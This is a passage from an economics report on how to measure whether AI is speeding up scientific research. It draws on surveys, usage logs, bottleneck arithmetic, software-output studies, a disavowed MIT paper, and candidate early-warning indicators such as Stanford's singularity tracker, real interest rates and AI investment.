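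Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If the 7 hours saved don't already account for this, someone who spends a quarter of them checking saves a little over 5 hours.

The survey's most useful questions were about where work now gets stuck, which people can judge more easily than how long a task would have taken without AI. About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

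If a laboratory can test only ten hypotheses a month, thinking of fifteen helps only if AI also helps it choose the best ten, so a growing backlog of untested hypotheses is not a sign of faster discovery. Codreanu and colleagues found signs of a shift towards safer questions, which could reduce the gain from better choices.

### What the usage logs record

Logs record what people did with AI, so they don't depend on people's memories. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists on an OpenAI plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists looking for a new direction often asked AI to suggest what to investigate. Once they were working on a particular question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine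 or evaluate it.

They followed up on about a third of requests to ask for clarification, checking or revision. They probably checked the answers at least this often, because chat logs don't record someone opening the original paper or rerunning the code. In a survey for the same study, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, so the figure is mostly evidence of ChatGPT users' hopes.

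The largest of these studies to look only at research is Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analysed 207,000 research sessions from personal subscriptions in August and September 2026. Park Junghwan's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed account in Korean, explains the method. A language model identified which sessions were scientific work and assigned each of those to one of 7,262 research tasks. The table compares the percentage of sessions in four groups of tasks with the estimated percentage of research time that scientists spend on them.

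| Activity | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6 | 33.7 | 48.1 |
| Writing and communication | 16.0 | 32.0 | 17.6 |
| Gathering data | 28.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Relative to the time they spend on each activity, scientists used Claude least for the two they considered most important to their results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), 528 scientists in an accompanying survey ranked ideas first and gathering data second. Gathering data often involves physical work. The low figure for ideas may partly result from giving each session only one label, since someone may get an idea during a session about data analysis.

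The labels are also imperfect. On 5,000 artificial conversations with known answers, the language model identified the right field 83 percent of the time and the right task 69 percent. Broad categories are therefore more reliable than individual tasks. Park reports that the main correlations barely changed when Anthropic kept only the sessions the model had labelled with confidence.

Even perfectly labelled logs would not measure speed, because one session may replace a week of programming and another a dictionary lookup. The number of sessions also rises when a company wins customers from a rival. A log from one chatbot also leaves out other kinds of AI. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures, about as much as they use coding assistants.

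Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell the tools they studied. They chose the questions and the samples, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check the labels. Their interest in favorable results doesn't seem to have stopped them from publishing unfavorable ones, since Google published the growing backlogs and Anthropic published a trial in which its product didn't increase the number of papers. Anthropic's arrangement with METR and the universities partly addresses these problems. The outside researchers could publish unfavorable findings, but they saw only totals for each category and also had to rely on Claude to sort the conversations.

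### Why a tenfold gain can shrink to a doubling

The logs are most useful for finding out which parts of research AI has reached, because that matters more than how fast it does them. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 60 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 60 days shrink to 6, but the other 40 remain, so the project takes 46 days and is about 2.2 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so it could never be more than 2.5 times as fast. In general,

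speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

where s is the share of the time that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of time AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60 percent | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

Once AI is ten times as fast as a person at 60 percent of the work, making it even faster adds little to the overall speed. Extending it from 60 to 90 percent of the work more than doubles the overall speed. Anthropic estimates that gathering data takes 28.6 percent of research time. If AI did everything else instantly but didn't speed up data gathering, research would be at most 3.5 times as fast.

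The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that nobody reorganises the work. If the scientist spends the remaining 40 days waiting for cells to grow, they can run several projects at once, and the laboratory's yearly output may rise by more than 2.5 times even though no single project speeds up by more than that. If those 40 days are the scientist's own labour, the limit applies to output too. Changes in method could raise the limit, for example if simulations became good enough to replace some experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratory automation is still mostly confined to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

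### Scenarios from 2 to 16 times current output

Anthropic's study used an economic model to turn its estimates into scenarios for scientific output. One of its lead authors is Benjamin Jones, the economist who argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the field's bottlenecks. The table shows the results as multiples of current output, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026).

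| Scenario | Computational fields | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, widely adopted | 1.96 (computing), 2.02 (statistics) | 1.41 (chemistry) |
| AI does all non-physical work | 15 to 16 | 3 to 4 |

Nobody has observed any of these gains. Both scenarios hold the research budget constant, and neither fully accounts for the cost of equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses. If AI doubled the number of studies but they addressed less interesting questions, output in the model would double even though knowledge would not.

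The first scenario is close to simple bottleneck arithmetic. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), reports Anthropic's estimate that current AI, used to the full, could take over 27 to 52 percent of the researcher hours in a new study. If AI did that share instantly and at no cost, output would rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, almost exactly the range in the table. The doubling therefore depends on a judgement about which hours AI can replace, and that judgement relies on a language model's ratings of AI's abilities.

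The second scenario is much more sensitive to its assumptions. For a field to produce 16 times as much on the same budget, the cost of each result has to fall to about 6 percent of what it was. If the checking and deciding that people still had to do kept that cost at 12 percent, output would rise only about eightfold. In the laboratory sciences, physical work takes about 40 percent of researchers' time, which would limit the gain to 2.5 times under the simple formula. The model's figure is 3 or 4 times, so it must include another saving, perhaps because an hour of physical work costs less than an average hour of research.

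### From lines of code to software people use

Software development offers the best test of the bottleneck argument, because programmers adopted AI early and many keep their code on GitHub, a website that records each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, using Microsoft's internal data to find out when each started using AI. They compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer in the same calendar week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other programmers at the same time would have been misleading, because many who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

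The table gives output after the adoption of all three kinds of tool studied: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

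AI agents that work alongside a programmer raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. Releases may have risen less partly because a programmer who starts more projects this year might not release them until next year.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks, which they call weak links. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. If code and human review matter equally and the amount of review stays the same, twice as much code would raise finished output by 21 percent, ten times as much would raise it by 26 percent, and any further increase would add almost nothing.

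The gains were smaller again when measured by how much people used the software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in three of the four app marketplaces the economists examined and changed little in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of the apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need more time to discover them.

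The study has limits. The adopters chose when to start using AI, so they may have started just before a busy period, although the economists matched them with people who had been equally active over the previous twelve weeks. The comparison with the year before could also pick up other changes in the industry. App stores leave out the software that companies write for themselves, where AI might be more useful. None of this seems likely to explain a drop from 17 times to 1.3 times. Science may lose even more of the initial gain, since a programmer can test code in seconds and scientific ideas usually take longer to test.

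### The paper that MIT disavowed

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. Economists believed for about six months that this study had followed AI from research tasks to products. The paper described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, randomly choosing which teams received it first. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, and that patent filings rose by 39 percent and new product prototypes by 17 percent.

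Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely. Early in 2025, a computer scientist who knew the materials field asked them questions about the work that they could not resolve, and they took the matter to MIT. After a confidential review, the university announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not publish the details, citing student privacy, and said the author was no longer at the university.

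The results had been welcome because they filled the largest gap in the evidence. Other experiments timed short tasks, often in programming or writing, while studies of patents compared companies that had chosen to adopt AI with companies that had not. This study seemed to combine working scientists, random assignment and results at three successive stages, all within about two years. The results were also easy to believe because the gains were large but not absurd, and they shrank from materials to prototypes, which was consistent with the bottleneck argument.

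Surveys and policy papers written before May 2025 may still cite these figures, which are not usable as evidence in either direction. According to Faisal, the paper on the trial with social scientists describes it as the first randomized evaluation of lasting access to AI tools in researchers' ongoing work. The trial tracked the researchers' output only as far as papers, so there is still no randomized evidence on whether AI leads scientists to more patents or products.

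## Could any measure serve as an early warning threshold

By late 2026, people were solving hard mathematical problems far faster than before, and AI research had probably sped up too, but total factor productivity (TFP) growth had not risen. A government that wanted to prepare for faster innovation, perhaps by hiring patent examiners or drug reviewers, would have to decide which of these measures to act on. One option is to agree in advance on an early warning threshold, a value that a measure would have to cross for people to treat it as a sign that innovation has sped up.

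### False alarms and late alarms

People have to set the threshold before they see the data, or they can pick whichever series has just risen. They also have to decide in advance how to do the calculation. Anthropic chose a doubling as the threshold for its own research, and informed people still disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. A good measure crosses the threshold soon after innovation speeds up, rarely crosses it by chance, and doesn't rise just because AI has made the thing being counted easier to produce.

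It is hard to find a measure that crosses a warning threshold soon after a speedup but rarely crosses it by chance. Suppose a speedup raises an indicator by one standard deviation, and an analyst takes one independent reading a year. The analyst can set the threshold at the 80th, 95th or 99th percentile of the readings expected without a speedup. The last column assumes a 10 percent chance, before the reading, that innovation had sped up.

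| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after a real speedup | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 5 years | 1.8 years | 24 percent |
| 95th percentile | 20 years | 3.9 years | 37 percent |
| 99th percentile | 100 years | 10.8 years | 51 percent |

Even at the 95th percentile, most alarms are false because real speedups are rare. Of 1,000 such situations, 100 involve a real speedup, and about 26 of those produce an alarm in a given year, while the other 900 produce 45 false alarms. The regime-switching models of productivity growth involve the same choice. Acting at a probability of 50 percent gives earlier alarms than waiting for 90 percent, but also more false ones.

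A larger speedup would make the threshold much easier to choose. If the speedup raised the indicator by three standard deviations instead of one, a threshold at the 95th percentile would catch it in the first year about 91 percent of the time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth by 2030, and an extreme one in which GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Almost any threshold would catch the extreme scenario, but no threshold based on national statistics would catch the modest one in time to be useful.

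### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus designed a set of tests for the extreme case, an economic singularity. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), a draft of an article published in 2021, defines a singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

In Nordhaus's model, whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how easily computers and software, or "information capital", can replace labour and other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, information capital takes a growing share of production as it improves. Growth then keeps accelerating because the economy can use information capital to produce more of it. If the elasticity is below one, the scarce inputs become a bottleneck, and better computers eventually make little difference. Nordhaus simulated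 an economy with a fixed labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10 percent more effective each year. Growth exploded after about 70 years.

The table gives Nordhaus's results for the United States. The last column shows what the Stanford Digital Economy Lab did with each test when it built its own tracker.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|---|
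| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, because timely estimates are hard to make |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Kept |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Kept |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Negative | Dropped, because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Kept |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped, because no regular data exist |

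Nordhaus then estimated how far away a singularity might be. In the simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent. The actual share was around 40 percent and had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year, so at that rate it would reach 80 percent around 2100. Nordhaus called this a primitive exercise, and it is weak evidence about timing because it assumes a steady rise in the share, when the theory predicts that the rise will accelerate.

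A threshold needs a direction as well as a value. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output as a singularity approached. Stanford's economists expect each unit of capital to eventually produce more, so output would grow faster than capital. Someone who hadn't chosen between these theories beforehand could present either result as a sign of a singularity.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

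The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) applies one rule to twelve American data series every month to look for a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

For each series, the researchers fit a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They also estimate how far the series tends to stray from the line and how long it takes to return. They then generate many artificial histories with the same trend and kind of swings. They refit the line to each history, since they can't know the true trend exactly, and simulate the years after 2019. This gives them the range of values that ordinary swings could produce.

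They then compare the latest one-year average with that range. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against it, and anything else is neutral. For series that are shares, such as capital's share of income, they first apply a formula that keeps the simulated values between 0 and 100 percent.

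The results are hard to attribute to AI because the researchers centre the simulated values on where the trend line stood in 2010, as if the trend had stopped that year. Suppose a share started at 30 percent in 1997 and rose by half a point a year, with swings of about 2 points around the line. The line would stand at 36.5 percent in 2010, so the threshold for strong evidence would be about 39.8 percent (36.5 + 1.645 × 2). The share would pass that by 2017 and reach 44.5 percent in 2026, so it would count as strong evidence even though its trend had not changed since 1997.

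The researchers chose this because they count the persistence of an old trend as evidence. That makes sense for asking whether the economy is on a path towards transformation, but it is a poor way to find out whether generative AI has changed the path.

On July 1, 2026, the twelve series stood as follows.

| Evidence | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
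| Mild | Real interest rates; information processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, output per hour and energy use; two measures of capital's share of the value added along supply chains |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists seven indicators as neutral, three as mild and two as strong for May. The count differs from the one in an earlier edition of the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which still listed real interest rates as neutral. The lab found no decisive evidence of transformation both times.

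If only chance were at work, an average of 2.4 of the twelve series would be at or above the 80th percentile (12 × 0.2), but six were. If the series were independent, chance would produce six or more only about 2 percent of the time. But the two series with strong evidence continue trends that began before generative AI. Without them, four of the remaining ten series are at or above the 80th percentile, and chance would produce four or more about 12 percent of the time. The true probability is probably higher, because the series tend to move together. For example, a boom in data centres raises spending on computers, software and electricity.

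A rule that issued a warning whenever any one series showed strong evidence would often give false alarms. With twelve independent series, at least one would reach the 95th percentile by chance 46 percent of the time. Checking every month creates more chances for a false alarm, as with quarterly drug approvals, but fewer than independent readings would, because successive readings of a one-year average share most of their data.

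The series above the 80th percentile mostly measure what companies buy or how income is divided. TFP growth, the series closest to innovation, was neutral. Stanford's researchers chose direct measures of economic impact over leading indicators, so the tracker is better suited to confirming a transformation than to giving early warning of one.

### Real interest rates

Financial markets could react sooner, because investors trade on what they expect to happen. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that expectations of transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or think AI may kill everyone, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

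In a simple version of the theory,

real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + p

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth rate of consumption, γ reflects how much they want to even out their consumption over time, and p is the annual probability of extinction. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, g is 2 percent and p is zero, the real rate is 3 percent. If investors came to expect 10 percent growth, it would rise to 11 percent. If they expected ordinary growth but a 2 percent risk of extinction each year, it would rise to 5 percent.

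In the online post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The 30-year rate on inflation-protected government bonds was still only about 2.7 percent in 2026.

Markets have not reacted to AI news as the simple theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. The pattern held when they left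 out any three releases, so a few unusual dates don't explain it.

Taken literally, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Economists have suggested other explanations. If most of the gains go to shareholders, households that rely on safe bonds could expect to become poorer even as the economy grows faster. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

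Uncertainty can also hold down interest rates, because people save more when they are unsure of the future. In the model in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), expected long-run growth rises to about 7 percent a year, but the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which Wachter and Wachter estimate could offset another 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in US bond yields. In his draft, Nordhaus predicts that real rates would instead fall to zero as capital became superintelligent.

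Rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI. A government that borrows more may have to offer higher yields, and a central bank can raise rates to fight inflation. Stanford's July reading for real interest rates could reflect either. Real interest rates would make a poor threshold because so much else affects them and economists don't agree on which way AI should move them.

### What companies invest

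Investment in AI is easier to interpret because companies that expected little from AI would not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Wachter and Wachter found that total capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is about $755 billion.

They then calculated how much more productive AI would have to be to justify the spending. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the companies' 2022 spending only replaced what wore out. The companies would then have owned $620 billion of capital (155 ÷ 0.25). Suppose they decide to own m times as much. Over four years, they have to replace a quarter of the old stock once, buy the additional capital, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining years. As a multiple of the old stock,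 their total spending is

0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m = 1.75m − 0.75

Wachter and Wachter put spending for 2024–27 at $2,452 billion, or about 3.95 times the old stock, which makes m about 2.7. In their model, companies want capital in proportion to its productivity, so managers must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen 2.7-fold. The sector was only about 3 percent of the economy, so that rise would add about 5 percent to GDP by 2030 if no further breakthroughs followed.

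Three quarters of the spending in the estimate comes from forecasts for 2026 and 2027. Carollo and colleagues also report that data centres have pushed up the cost of inputs such as memory chips, so part of the increase in spending may reflect higher prices rather than more confidence in AI's productivity.

A bigger problem is that managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point to the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than customers needed. Rivals may also overbuild because each hopes to win a market that can't support them all. If half the spending was a mistake, the formula would give a productivity gain of about 1.6-fold instead of 2.7.

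Share prices, like capital spending, reflect what people expect to earn from AI. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) reports one investor's view that the prices of the main AI companies imply an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for the next five to ten years. But a company could earn a great deal by automating customer service without speeding up research at all.

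### The indicators compared

The table rates each measure as an early warning of faster innovation. The delay includes the time it takes for faster research to affect the measure and, for the noisiest measures, the years of data needed to recognise the change.

| Indicator | Delay | Noise | Attribution to AI | Measure inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of research tasks | Months | High in small trials | Good | Low |
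| Logs of AI use | Weeks | Low | Good for use, poor for speed | High |
| Solved problems | Up to a year | Moderate | Usually good | Low, but attention shifts |
| Pace of AI research | Up to a year | Moderate | Disputed | Moderate |
| Scientific papers | Months | Very low | Poor | Severe |
| Patent applications outside AI, filed in two jurisdictions | 2 to 4 years | Low | Poor | Moderate |
| Drugs entering trials | 2 to 5 years | Low | Fair | Moderate |
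| Drug approvals | 13 years or more | High | Poor | Low |
| Output per hour | A decade or more | High | Poor | Low |
| TFP | 20 years or more for a one-point rise | Very high | Poor | Low |
| Research productivity | As for TFP | Very high | Depends on how AI spending counts | Low |
| Real interest rates | Days | High | Poor, direction disputed | None |
| AI investment | Months | Low | Good for spending, poor for discovery | Mistaken optimism |

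Solved problems have the best combination of ratings, but they cover only a small part of innovation, in fields where a computer can check the answer. The measures that cover the whole economy are too slow to give an early warning. Combining indicators could help, as long as they don't all go wrong for the same reason.

### A staged rule

In a staged rule, a fast measure triggers scrutiny, and a slower one is then used to check whether the alarm was right. A false alarm at the first stage does little harm, because the only response is to collect better data.

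Requiring both measures to signal a speedup before issuing a warning reduces false alarms but misses more real speedups. Suppose the fast measure gives a false alarm in 20 percent of years and the slower one in 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in the same year only 1 percent of the time. But if each measure detects 80 percent of real speedups, both will detect only 64 percent of them.

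The two measures must be independent, because a boom in data-centre construction, for example, can raise both AI investment and output per hour without any increase in discovery. If the fast measure gave a false alarm in 20 percent of years, and the slower one also did in a quarter of those years, both would be wrong in 5 percent of years. The first stage would then have done nothing to reduce false alarms. A count of solved problems and a count of patent applications in other fields would be a better pair, because they have little in common except the underlying pace of research.

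The table shows a hypothetical rule of this kind. The cutoffs are illustrative, and the dates assume that research across many fields sped up in 2026.

| Response | Measure and threshold | Earliest crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data on research inputs and run trials | People solve problems from a secret random sample at three times the old rate for a year | End of 2027 |
| Prepare patent offices and regulators for more work | Patent applications outside AI, filed in two jurisdictions, are 20 percent above trend for two years running | Mid-2029 |
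| Revise long-term growth forecasts | TFP growth averages 1.6 points above its old rate for three years | Mid-2030s |

The patent threshold can't be crossed before mid-2029 because applications filed at the end of 2027 stay confidential for 18 months. The usual variation in annual growth would push the three-year average of TFP growth above its threshold about 5 percent of the time, and a real acceleration of 2.4 points would do so about 80 percent of the time. A smaller acceleration could easily be missed, so a negative result at the last stage should not outweigh the earlier results.

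### Testing the rule on the 1990s

The productivity boom of the 1990s offers a partial test. Nobody kept a random sample of open problems then, so the first stage has to use other evidence. Suppose officials had begun scrutiny in autumn 1996 based on the evidence that persuaded Alan Greenspan that year, which was heavy investment in computers and executives' reports of gains. Suppose also that, for confirmation, they had required the Kalman filter's estimate of trend productivity growth to reach 1.7 percent, half a percentage point above its January 1996 level.

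With only the data available at the time, the filter would have confirmed the boom in January 2000, more than three years after the trigger and no sooner than professional forecasters recognised it. Kahn and Rich's model, which uses consumption and pay as well as productivity, would probably have confirmed it in 1999.

The first stage would therefore not have led to earlier confirmation, but officials would have known for three years that there was something to investigate. They might have asked sooner why the official figures showed almost no productivity growth while companies were reporting large gains.

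Officials could have confirmed the boom a year earlier by requiring a rise of only 0.2 points. But the filter's estimate moved by that much in ordinary years too. It fell by 0.2 points between 1996 and 1997, in the middle of the acceleration, and again between 2001 and 2002.

Real interest rates would have been a better trigger than their recent behaviour suggests. Klein notes that they rose during the 1990s boom, from a level well above today's. But this doesn't show that they rose early enough to serve as a warning, and one episode isn't enough to establish which way rates should move.

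The 1980s are a harder test, because investment in computers could have set off the same trigger a decade before productivity picked up. Without a deadline for confirmation, someone could have claimed in 2000 that an alarm from 1985 had been right. A five-year deadline would have rejected the 1980s alarm and accepted the 1996 one, but that deadline is easy to choose now that we know when productivity picked up.

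If TFP were the only way to confirm an alarm about AI, a five-year deadline would be too short. Extra research funding has historically taken 8 to 15 years to raise TFP, so the rule would reject a real speedup before it showed up in the productivity statistics. A 15-year deadline would avoid that mistake but leave the alarm unresolved until the early 2040s. The middle stage therefore matters most, because patent applications could confirm or reject an alarm within a few years, although they would not show whether the inventions were useful or whether AI was responsible for them.
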